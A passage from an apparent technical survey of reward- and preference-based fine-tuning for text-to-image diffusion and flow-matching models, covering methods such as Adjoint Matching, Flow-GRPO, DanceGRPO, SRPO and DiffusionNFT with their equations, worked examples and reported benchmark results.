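Jiang and colleagues argue that long DPO training overfits the preference data. In a toy experiment with eight clusters of points, half of them labelled as good, a small diffusion model trained with Diffusion-DPO missed the ideal distribution and eventually collapsed. They propose training only lightly and strengthening the effect during sampling, in the same way that classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of a prompt. Their method, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), runs both models at each step and combines their predictions:

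$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting $w = 0$ gives the reference model, $w = 1$ gives the DPO model, and a larger $w$ exaggerates the changes from DPO training. If the DPO model had reached its ideal distribution, proportional to $p_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, multiplying the log-ratio by $w$ would give a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{ref}} \exp(wr/\beta)$. Using $w$ is therefore roughly like dividing $\beta$ by $w$, except that users can adjust it without retraining. The match is approximate because the sampler combines predictions for noisy latents instead of finished images.

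A second version, contrastive PGD (cPGD), drops the DPO loss. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, both with the ordinary diffusion loss, and samples with

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{+} - \epsilon_{-})$$

The rejected images affect the result only during sampling, when the method subtracts the second copy's prediction, so neither copy has to become worse at denoising anything. Training also doesn't require paired images.

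The table shows how often each method beat the original model, averaged over six automatic scorers and two sets of prompts. Jiang and colleagues used the released models for the other methods.

| Method | SD v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Diffusion-KTO | 69.9% | not tested |
| MaPO | not tested | 60.8% |
| SPO | 61.0% | 76.9% |
| PGD | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| cPGD | 68.8% | 70.8% |

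PGD improves on Diffusion-DPO with SDXL but not with Stable Diffusion v1.5, where Diffusion-KTO also beats cPGD. SPO has the highest average on SDXL despite its poor CLIP result. PGD's own DPO model was trained at a much lower learning rate than the released Diffusion-DPO model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance. Applying PGD's learned change to the released model is a cleaner test, and it raised that model's average from 65.2% to 74.8% on SDXL and from 63.8% to 66.1% on Stable Diffusion v1.5. These are all automatic scores, and they fall again when $w$ goes much above 6.

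PGD doubles the computation needed to generate each image, and cPGD combines predictions from three networks. Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to reproduce cPGD's combined predictions, which removes the extra computation during sampling, and it still scored better than the models they compared it with. In *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) also leave the generator's weights unchanged, but they steer it with a small network trained to predict the reward from noisy latents.

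## 2024 to 2026: reward-gradient training after DRaFT

Researchers also worked on three weaknesses of DRaFT. Its objective maximises the reward without specifying what distribution of images the model should produce, so the result depends on when training stops. Its practical versions train only the last few denoising steps, because the gradient explodes over longer chains. It also needs a differentiable reward.

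Reward gradients cause over-optimisation even without training the model. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses them to adjust one image at a time during sampling. The method has to pull the adjusted noise predictions back towards the model's own to limit reward hacking. On Stable Diffusion 3, it raised HPSv2, the score it optimised, from 29.7 to 43.8, while picking the best of ten images reached 32.1. But the two methods' ImageReward scores were almost the same, at 1.29 and 1.27.

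### Adjoint Matching and the starting noise

The KL-penalised objective has a known solution, the reference distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) aim to train a model that samples from exactly this distribution. They treat fine-tuning as stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering a random process at the lowest cost. The random process is the reference model's sampler with fresh noise at every step, and the control is the change that training makes to the sampler's direction. In the limit of very small steps, the cost of the control is the same as DPOK's per-step KL penalty.

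Adding this penalty alone does not give the right distribution. The sampler always draws its starting noise from the same Gaussian, so training can only reweight the images that each starting noise can lead to. Suppose two starting noises, A and B, are equally likely, and each can lead to a good image with a reward of 1 or a dull one with a reward of 0. The reference model produces the good image 10% of the time from A and 90% of the time from B.

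- Overall, the reference model produces the good image 50% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model would produce it $e/(1+e) = 73\%$ of the time.
- With the starting noises fixed, the optimal control raises the good image's share from 10% to 23% for A and from 90% to 96% for B. The average is only 60%.

The bias is worst with a deterministic sampler, where each starting noise leads to one image and there is nothing to reweight.

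Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias with a "memoryless" noise schedule. It adds so much fresh noise early in sampling that the finished image is independent of the starting noise. In the example, A and B would then both lead to the good image 50% of the time, and reweighting would give 73% for each. For a flow-matching model with $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, the variance of the fresh noise per unit of time is

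$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{2t}{1-t}$$

The memoryless schedule is infinite at pure noise ($t = 1$) and falls to zero at the finished image, so the code shifts it slightly to avoid dividing by zero. For a diffusion model, it corresponds to the original DDPM sampler. Only training requires this schedule, and users can then sample with any schedule, including a deterministic one.

### Turning the gradient into a regression target

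One update of Adjoint Matching goes as follows.

1. Generate images with the current model and the memoryless schedule, storing every latent.
2. Compute the reward gradient at each finished latent and divide it by $\beta$.
3. Carry it back to the earlier latents with the chain rule, differentiating through the frozen reference model.
4. Train the network at each stored latent to match a target built from the result.

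Let $g_t$ be the gradient that arrives at step $t$, and let $h$ be the step size. Step 3 computes

$$g_0 = \frac{1}{\beta}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}, \qquad g_t = \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-h}^{\text{ref}}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} g_{t-h}$$

DRaFT uses the same recursion but differentiates through the model in training. In control theory, $g_t$ is the adjoint, up to its sign. The loss is

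$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \left\lVert \frac{2}{\sigma_t}\big(v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\big) + \sigma_t\, g_t \right\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the predicted velocity. The target for $v_\theta$ is therefore $v_{\text{ref}} - \frac{t}{1-t}\,g_t$. Since the velocity points from the image towards the noise, subtracting $g_t$ steers sampling towards a higher reward. Training holds $g_t$ constant, so the gradient for the weights passes through the network only once per step.

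Suppose one number in the latent has a standard normal distribution under the reference model, the reward is that number, and $\beta = 1$. The ideal distribution is then the same Gaussian with its mean moved from 0 to 1. At $t = 0.5$, $g_t$ is 1 and the target velocity is 1 below the reference velocity. At $t = 0.9$, $g_t$ is 0.12 because the noisy latent has little influence on the finished image, but the factor $t/(1-t)$ is 9, so the correction is 1.10. Applying the corrections at every step moves the mean by exactly 1.

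The full gradient of the control problem has two more terms, which depend on how the control changes with the latent. Adjoint Matching leaves them out because they cancel on average at the optimum. Leaving them out also saves computation. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that the simplified recursion therefore does not generally give the true gradient during training, although it preserves the optimal solution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is the only critical point of the Adjoint Matching loss.

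### Reward and diversity compared with DRaFT

The team trained a flow-matching model on ImageReward, using 40,000 prompts in each of three runs, and tested it on 1,000 others. They gave every method roughly the same wall-clock time. In the table, diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured with DreamSim, a network that compares images. All images come from deterministic sampling.

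| Method | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| Diffusion-DPO loss | 27.77 | 17.92 | 17.30 | 54.11 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Adjoint Matching, $1/\beta = 1{,}000$ | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, $1/\beta = 12{,}500$ | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

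With the larger reward weight, Adjoint Matching matched DRaFT-1 on HPSv2, which neither method trained on, and lost less of the original model's diversity (about a third, compared with half for DRaFT-1). It had a smaller advantage over DRaFT-40, which came close on HPSv2 and diversity and was clearly worse only at matching the prompt. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues plotted the tradeoff between reward and diversity for DRaFT-1 alone.

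The Diffusion-DPO result is weak evidence about the published method, because the team sampled the pairs from the model being trained and labelled them with ImageReward, whereas Wallace and colleagues used human choices between existing images.

These results are good evidence that Adjoint Matching reduces over-optimisation, because it kept more variety at the same held-out score. But the theory doesn't predict this variety at the reward weights used. With $1/\beta = 12{,}500$, the ideal model would produce an image about 270,000 times as often as one that was equally likely under the base model but had an ImageReward score 0.001 lower, so it would draw almost the same picture every time. The trained model was still varied, so it was probably far from that optimum, and longer training might have reduced its diversity further. The comparison also had no human judges.

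### Reinforce Adjoint Matching

Adjoint Matching still needs a reward gradient, a long sampling run with fresh noise, and a backward pass along that run. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (RAM; Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) removes all three. It starts from the same control problem but, like DDPO, uses only the reward's value.

In the ideal model, training should change how likely each finished image is, but not how noise is added to a given image. RAM can therefore generate an image with any sampler and add noise to it with the usual mixing formula, instead of using the sampler's intermediate images. This substitution is exact at the start of training and at the optimum because RAM's images come from the current model. Diffusion-DPO also trains on forward-noised images, but takes them from a fixed dataset that other models produced.

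For each image, RAM gets the reward once and adds noise eight times independently. At each noisy latent, the network learns to match

$$\hat{v} = v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c) + r\,\big((\epsilon - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon - x_0$ is the target that ordinary flow-matching training uses for this image. The reward $r$ is measured relative to the average reward of 24 images for the same prompt, so it can be negative. If both models predict 0.5 and the ordinary target is 0.8, a reward of 1 moves the target to 0.8 and a reward of −1 moves it to 0.2. RAM trains the model to imitate images that score above the average and avoid those that score below it, while the reference prediction keeps the model near the original.

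The formula omits a term for how the control's future cost depends on the current latent, so RAM's solution differs from the KL-penalised optimum except in special cases, such as a Gaussian reference distribution with a linear reward. The two also agree when the reward is weak. Bergmeister and colleagues worked out several ways to keep the term, but found them either too noisy or too computationally demanding for image models.

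Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained separately for composition (GenEval), legible text and PickScore. The table compares RAM with Flow-GRPO, a 2025 policy-gradient method. As a separate check, the last two columns give the average ImageReward score on DrawBench prompts. The original model scored 0.82 on this measure.

| Training reward | Original | Flow-GRPO | RAM | Flow-GRPO, check | RAM, check |
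|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| Legible text | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | 21.79 | 23.31 | 23.67 | 1.28 | 1.36 |

RAM reached Flow-GRPO's best reward in 34 to 50 times fewer updates, with similar compute per update. On GenEval, RAM's whole run took 270 updates at 0.66 GPU-hours each, or about 180 GPU-hours.

On composition and PickScore, ImageReward rose along with the training reward, which suggests that RAM improved the images without exploiting the scorer. On text rendering, RAM clearly over-optimised the reward, as ImageReward fell to 0.44 and the other four quality measures also fell. Two other fast methods did much worse, scoring −0.85 and −0.97 on ImageReward, so RAM reduces the damage. Bergmeister and colleagues suggest a smaller reward weight or earlier stopping, but both protect image quality by giving up some of the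 reward. They did not compare RAM with Adjoint Matching on images, or ask people to judge the results.

### Direct-Align: scoring images from early steps

Other researchers kept the reward gradient but changed where it enters the denoising process. ReFL cannot train early steps because its one-step estimate of the image is too poor to score. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Direct-Align, which avoids this problem. The method generates a finished image and adds known noise to it, so it can recover the image exactly from any step with $x_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon)/\alpha_t$.

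An exact recovery would leave the network nothing to learn, so Direct-Align uses the network's prediction for a small share $\Delta\sigma$ of the noise and the true noise for the rest:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\sigma_t - \Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

In the early-step example from the section on ReFL, the clean value was 0.5, the true noise was 1.0 and the network predicted 0.9. With $\alpha_t = 0.28$ and $\sigma_t = 0.96$, ReFL's estimate of the clean value was 0.843. Direct-Align with $\Delta\sigma = 0.05$ gives 0.518, so the reward model receives an almost clean image, and its gradient still reaches the network's prediction at a high noise level. The gradient is only approximate because it leaves out how a changed early prediction would affect the later steps of a real sampling run.

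Shen and colleagues add noise at several levels to each image and give late steps less weight. To test this weighting, they used PickScore to train one model on the earliest quarter of the steps, one on the latest quarter and one on all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three models' images and marked the worst one if it was over-saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. Training on late steps led to far more marked images than training on early steps, and training on all steps still led to many.

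### SRPO: adjusting the reward through the prompt

Reward models have tastes of their own. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 favours reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. Their full method, semantic relative preference optimization (SRPO), tries to cancel these biases by scoring each image twice. One score uses the prompt with a wanted quality added, such as realism, and the other uses the prompt with an unwanted quality. The reward is the difference. For a scorer that compares image features $f(x)$ with text features $C$, this is

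$$r(x) = f(x)^\top (C_{\text{wanted}} - C_{\text{unwanted}})$$

If a reddish tint raises both scores equally, the difference between them stays the same. Users can also change the target style by changing the added words, without training a new reward model.

The team fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, a large open flow-matching model, with HPSv2.1. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation, which covered 500 prompts with five annotators per prompt. The middle columns give the share of images rated "excellent", the highest of four grades. DanceGRPO is another policy-gradient method.

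| Method | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GPU-hours (H20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | none |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align alone | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

Every method except SRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered the share of images that people rated excellent overall. If each prompt counts as one rating, the standard error on the original model's 5.3% is about one percentage point, so these small declines may be due to chance. SRPO left HPSv2.1 unchanged, but people rated its images excellent much more often, and that increase is far too large to be due to chance. HPSv2.1 was therefore a poor guide to human ratings of these models.

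Direct-Align alone did no better than the original model, so training the early steps was not enough to prevent over-optimisation. Most of SRPO's improvement must come from the relative reward. Human evaluations give stronger evidence that SRPO reduces over-optimisation than they do for any other method in this section. However, training lasted only ten minutes on 32 processors, and a longer run might still expose faults that the subtraction does not cancel.

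The evaluation somewhat favoured SRPO, because the team trained it for realism and then asked people to rate realism. However, adding words about realism to the original model's prompts did not produce equally realistic pictures. SRPO also depends on which words are common in the scorer's training data. "Cyberpunk" is rare in the HPSv2 data, and training with that word produced grid-like artefacts. Although SRPO's pictures were more attractive, they did not follow prompts more closely, and it scored slightly lower on GenEval than the original model, 0.665 against 0.678.

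### Learning a substitute for the reward

When the reward has no derivative, developers can train a network to approximate it and use the network's gradient. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that generate an image in one or two steps. Policy gradients work badly on such models. A two-step sampler adds fresh noise only once, so DDPO's log-probability covers only the first step. Small changes to the noisy latent can also alter the image drastically.

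Their method, LaSRO, has two stages.

1. Generate several images for a prompt, score them with the true reward, and train the substitute on the resulting preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Fine-tune the generator with the substitute's gradient, pausing regularly to retrain the substitute on new images scored by the true reward.

The substitute is built from the encoder of SDXL's denoising network. It scores latents directly, so training avoids backpropagating through the decoder. Retraining the substitute matters because the generator soon produces images unlike those the substitute first learned from.

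Jia and colleagues tested LaSRO on a two-step model, using ImageReward's scores but not its gradient. On prompts from outside the training set, LaSRO raised the average score from 0.78 to 1.00, while two-step versions of DDPO and Diffusion-DPO reached 0.83 and 0.82. LaSRO also did better than training on ImageReward's gradient. It improved two rewards that have no derivative, one based on yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture and one that compares a generated caption with the prompt.

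There is little evidence that LaSRO reduces over-optimisation. Retraining corrects the substitute reward where it disagrees with the true reward, but the generator can still exploit the true reward's errors. Jia and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by Fréchet inception distance, so they reported results from before image quality had suffered too much. Those results don't show what further training would do.

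*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers somewhat better evidence with a newer version of the idea. The substitute reward is the log-ratio of a second diffusion model to a reference model, as in Diffusion-DPO. The second model learns to rank a prompt's above-average images over the rest. The few-step generator samples deterministically, so each intermediate latent leads to one known image and can be labeled with that image's reward. A KL penalty keeps the generator's distribution near the pretrained model's. With four network calls per image, the GenEval score rose from 61% to 92%, compared with 63% for the original model with 80 calls. Luo and colleagues found no loss on quality measures outside the training reward.

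## 2025 and 2026: reinforcement learning returns with flow-matching models

In early 2025, developers of production image models mostly relied on ReFL and variants of DPO, according to *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025). DDPO and DPOK had become unstable when the set of prompts grew. That May, *DanceGRPO* and *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought policy gradients back.

Reinforcement learning returned partly because developers now wanted to use rewards that are impractical to differentiate, and a policy gradient needs only the reward's value. A program can count the giraffes in a picture or check the spelling on a sign, but neither result has a useful derivative. Large vision-language models can judge more complicated requests, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, consider them too computationally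 demanding to differentiate through.

Research on language models produced a better algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which helped train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. It doesn't need a value network, the second network that DPOK trained to predict rewards. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes GRPO as more stable than methods with a value network.

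The memory saving mattered because the base models had grown. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 2.5 billion parameters and FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion. Both are flow-matching models, which normally sample deterministically, so their denoising steps have no usable likelihood for a policy gradient.

### Adding noise without changing the distribution

A flow-matching model mixes image and noise as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. Its usual sampler moves from $t$ to $t-h$ with $x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta$. Flow-GRPO replaces this with

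$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - \frac{h\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{\epsilon} + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;z, \qquad \hat{\epsilon} = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The quantity $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the latent. Each step therefore removes a little more of the old noise than usual and puts new noise in its place.

For small steps, the two changes balance. Individual trajectories become random, but the latents at each noise level keep the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler. Liu and colleagues prove this with the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a probability density changes over time. Fresh noise spreads the density out, and the extra noise removal, which follows the gradient of the log-density, concentrates it by the same amount.

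Each step is now a Gaussian with a width of $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}$, so its log-probability has the same simple form as in DDPO. The amount of noise follows

$$\sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

With $a = 0.1$, sampling explored too little and the reward rose slowly. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up training, while much larger values damaged the images so badly that they received no reward. The chosen schedule, with $a = 0.7$, has the same shape as Adjoint Matching's memoryless schedule but only about a quarter of its variance. The starting noise therefore still influences the finished image, which leaves the bias that Adjoint Matching was designed to remove.

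### From four rewards to four advantages

One round of Flow-GRPO goes as follows.

1. Generate 24 images for each prompt, using ten stochastic steps, and store the latents.
2. Score the finished images.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage.
4. Update the model with a clipped policy gradient and a KL penalty, using the same advantage at every step of an image's trajectory.

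Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and the group has only four images. Flow-GRPO's counting reward is 1 minus the relative error in the count.

| Giraffes drawn | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.63 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.306. Training makes the steps that produced the two correct pictures more likely and those that produced the single giraffe less likely. The picture with three giraffes has an advantage of zero because its reward equals the mean, but its advantage would be positive in a group with a lower mean.

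Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in reward. If the four rewards were ten times closer together, the advantages would be the same, so tiny and perhaps meaningless differences in the reward model's scores can affect training as strongly as a miscount. If all four images receive the same reward, the group provides no reward signal.

Most of Flow-GRPO's update comes from two 2023 papers, DDPO and DPOK. DDPO treated denoising steps as actions, gave a single reward at the end and used a clipped loss. Flow-GRPO does the same, but its loss uses the group advantage instead of DDPO's normalised reward. The KL penalty on every step comes from DPOK. Flow-GRPO's main additions are a stochastic sampler for flow-matching models and an average reward computed from images generated together, which replaces DDPO's running averages for each prompt.

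Flow-GRPO also trains on images sampled in 10 steps, while users still sample with 40 deterministic steps. Using fewer steps made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The ten-step images have drifting colours and blurred details, but they are good enough for GRPO, which only compares images within a group. Going down to five steps did not reliably save more time.

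### What Flow-GRPO achieved

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with LoRA on 24 A800 GPUs. Training on GenEval's automatic checks raised the model's overall GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The counting score rose from 0.50 to 0.95, and the score for placing objects in the right positions rose from 0.24 to 0.99. On a separate task, accuracy at writing requested text rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

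GPT-4o scored 0.84 on GenEval, but the comparison favours Flow-GRPO, which trained with the same prompt templates and object detector that the test uses. Tests on new material are more informative. After the model trained on 60 kinds of object, its score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After it trained on groups of two to four objects, its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48, so it had learned something general about counting but was still wrong about half the time.

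The experiments also give better evidence about the KL penalty than DDPO and DPOK did in 2023. The table compares models with and without it. The DeQA model rates images for blur, damaged textures and similar faults. The last two columns use DrawBench prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
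| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Models trained with the penalty reached almost the same reward and preserved image quality much better on the first two tasks. They needed longer training, so the penalty did not work merely by stopping training early. On PickScore, removing the penalty hardly changed the quality scores, but different starting noises then produced nearly identical pictures. All of these scores are automatic. Liu and colleagues say that some prompts still showed reward hacking even with the penalty.

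The Flow-GRPO paper also compares its method with simpler updates on groups of the same size. Flow-GRPO beat supervised training on the best image in each group, reward-weighted training, and a DPO loss on the best and worst images. DPO with freshly generated images came second, ahead of DPO with images from the original model.

### DanceGRPO: more models and more prompts

Xue and colleagues used nearly the same algorithm to train Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1-dev and two video generators. They trained on more than 10,000 prompts, which addressed the main doubt about policy gradients. Their version adds the same amount of noise at every level and starts all the images for a prompt from the same noise. Separate starting noises had made video training unstable and led to reward hacking.

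DanceGRPO combines several reward models by adding their advantages instead of their raw scores, so that a model with a wide range of scores doesn't dominate. On FLUX.1-dev, training on HPSv2.1 alone gave pictures an unnatural, oily look and lowered the GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP similarity as a second reward made the pictures look more natural and raised GenEval to 0.687.

The team compared methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, training each on one reward at a time. The DPO version generated new images during training.

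| Training reward | Original | DanceGRPO | ReFL | DDPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.239 | 0.365 | 0.357 | 0.297 | 0.241 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.363 | 0.421 | 0.418 | 0.381 | 0.367 |

DanceGRPO clearly beat DDPO but only narrowly beat ReFL, so these results give little reason to prefer a policy gradient when the reward is differentiable. The advantage of a policy gradient is that it also works when the reward isn't differentiable. For example, DanceGRPO learned from a reward that was 1 above a threshold and 0 below it.

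DanceGRPO raised a motion-quality score for the video generator HunyuanVideo from 1.37 to 3.85. Xue and colleagues report that human artists consistently preferred the trained models, including FLUX.1-dev on 240 prompts. The SRPO team's annotators found no such improvement in their DanceGRPO version of FLUX.1-dev, perhaps because that version was trained only on the HPSv2.1 reward.

Xue and colleagues saw little difference without a KL penalty and left it out by default. This need not contradict Flow-GRPO's results. When Flow-GRPO trained on a preference scorer, removing the penalty also had little effect on its quality scores. It did make the images less varied, but the team could see this only by looking at several images for the same prompt.

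### One reward for every step

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage. A step that fixed the layout therefore gets the same credit as a later one that spoiled a face. Averaging over many images eventually separates their effects, but requires a lot of sampling.

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh noise only within a window of four steps out of 25 and samples the rest deterministically. All images for a prompt start from the same noise and are identical until the window begins, so any difference in their rewards must come from the noise added inside it. During training, the window moves from the early steps, which determine the layout, towards the late steps, which determine the details.

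The method trains only the steps in the window, which also reduces computation. MixGRPO-Flash reduces it further by using a faster solver for the deterministic steps after the window. Using that solver before the window would make its errors worse and damage the images. The table gives results on FLUX.1-dev.

| Method | Steps trained, of 25 | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
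| Original model | none | none | 0.313 | 1.088 |
| DanceGRPO | 14 | 291 | 0.356 | 1.436 |
| DanceGRPO | 4 | 150 | 0.334 | 1.335 |
| MixGRPO | 4 | 149 | 0.369 | 1.645 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, fixed window | 4 | 83 | 0.357 | 1.624 |

Training used several reward models together, so these scores partly reflect what the models were trained to optimize. When Li and colleagues trained on HPSv2.1 alone, ImageReward still reached 1.396 with MixGRPO and 1.141 with DanceGRPO. They also ran MixGRPO on HunyuanImage-3.0, an 80-billion-parameter model, using 512 GPUs.

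Zhu and colleagues describe other methods that change the trajectories or the rewards. Some split a trajectory into branches or group neighbouring steps into chunks. Others, such as Dense-GRPO, reward individual steps. How much these per-step rewards help depends on how reliably they stand in for the final score. The same difficulty arose with SPO, which uses a scorer trained for noisy latents.

Training trajectories can also be too short to cover the noise levels a model passes through in use. FLUX.1-dev may train with 16 steps but sample with 50, so the reward never trains it at most of those levels. *Pave-GRPO* (Ling, Bu and colleagues, 2026) splits each long step into two or three shorter ones, makes all but the last deterministic, and computes how likely this finer path was to reach the latent already sampled. The reward then trains the network at the intermediate levels too. This takes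 a few more network calls but no new images.

### Leftover noise and deterministic sampling

The balance between removing old noise and adding new noise is exact only for infinitely small steps. If Flow-GRPO takes ten equal steps with $a = 0.7$, then in the last step, from $t = 0.1$ to 0, $\sigma_t^2$ is $0.49 \times 0.1/0.9 = 0.054$. The formula adds noise of size $\sqrt{0.054 \times 0.1} = 0.074$ to a latent that should be clean, so the reward model scores a grainy image.

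Coefficients-Preserving Sampling, a method by Feng Wang and Zihao Yu, avoids this by fixing the total noise at each step:

$$x_{t-h} = (1-t+h)\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{(t-h)^2 - s^2}\;\hat{\epsilon} + s\,z$$

This is the older DDPM and DDIM sampling rule in flow-matching notation. The combined size of the old and new noise is always $t-h$, which is zero at the end of sampling. In MixGRPO, switching to this rule raised the average ImageReward score from 1.629 to 1.645 and HPSv2.1 from 0.367 to 0.369. These gains are small, perhaps because MixGRPO already adds noise in only a few steps.

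Another problem arises when users sample deterministically, without fresh noise. With the pretrained model, the stochastic and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution of images because the model's velocity matches the distribution of its latents. Reinforcement learning changes the velocity to raise the reward, and nothing in the policy gradient preserves that match, so the two samplers may produce different distributions after training.

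Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, measured the difference by training with DDPO at several noise levels $\eta$, where $\eta = 1$ is the ordinary DDPM level. The original model scored 0.32 on ImageReward and 20.69 on PickScore.

| Training reward | $\eta$ in training | Score, deterministic sampling | Score, stochastic sampling |
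|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| ImageReward | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| ImageReward | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| PickScore | 1.0 | 21.11 | 21.28 |
| PickScore | 1.2 | 21.17 | 21.33 |
| PickScore | 1.5 | 21.10 | 21.36 |

Deterministic sampling lost some of the gain from training in every case. At $\eta = 1.2$, it kept about 85% of the improvement in ImageReward and 75% in PickScore. The gap narrowed as training went on. Training with slightly more noise than usual gave the best deterministic results.

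Sheng and colleagues also prove that the gap vanishes over long denoising runs in simple Gaussian examples. For general networks, their bound grows with the noise level and contains a constant that depends on the model, so it doesn't determine the size of the gap in practice.

### DiffusionNFT: training on noised images

In September 2025, Zheng, Chen and colleagues proposed *DiffusionNFT*, which drops trajectory likelihoods. They objected that policy gradients let the network drift away from any valid noising process, require slow stochastic samplers, and complicate classifier-free guidance, since training has to handle two predictions. DiffusionNFT instead generates finished images, adds noise to them with the usual mixing formula, and trains with a version of the ordinary flow-matching loss.

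Like GRPO, it compares images for the same prompt. It turns each score into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{score} - \text{group mean}}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

where $Z$ is a scale such as the standard deviation of all scores. An average image gets 0.5. The method treats $r$ as the probability that the image belongs to a set of good images, and $1-r$ as the probability that it belongs to a set of bad ones.

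In principle, one could train one model on the good set and another on the bad set, then move the generator from the bad towards the good. DiffusionNFT gets the same direction from a single network. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the velocity of the frozen model that generated the images. The method defines two mixtures on opposite sides of it:

$$v_\theta^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta$$

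It then trains both to predict the ordinary target $v = \epsilon - x_0$, weighted by how good or bad the image is:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r\,\lVert v_\theta^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^- - v\rVert^2\Big]$$

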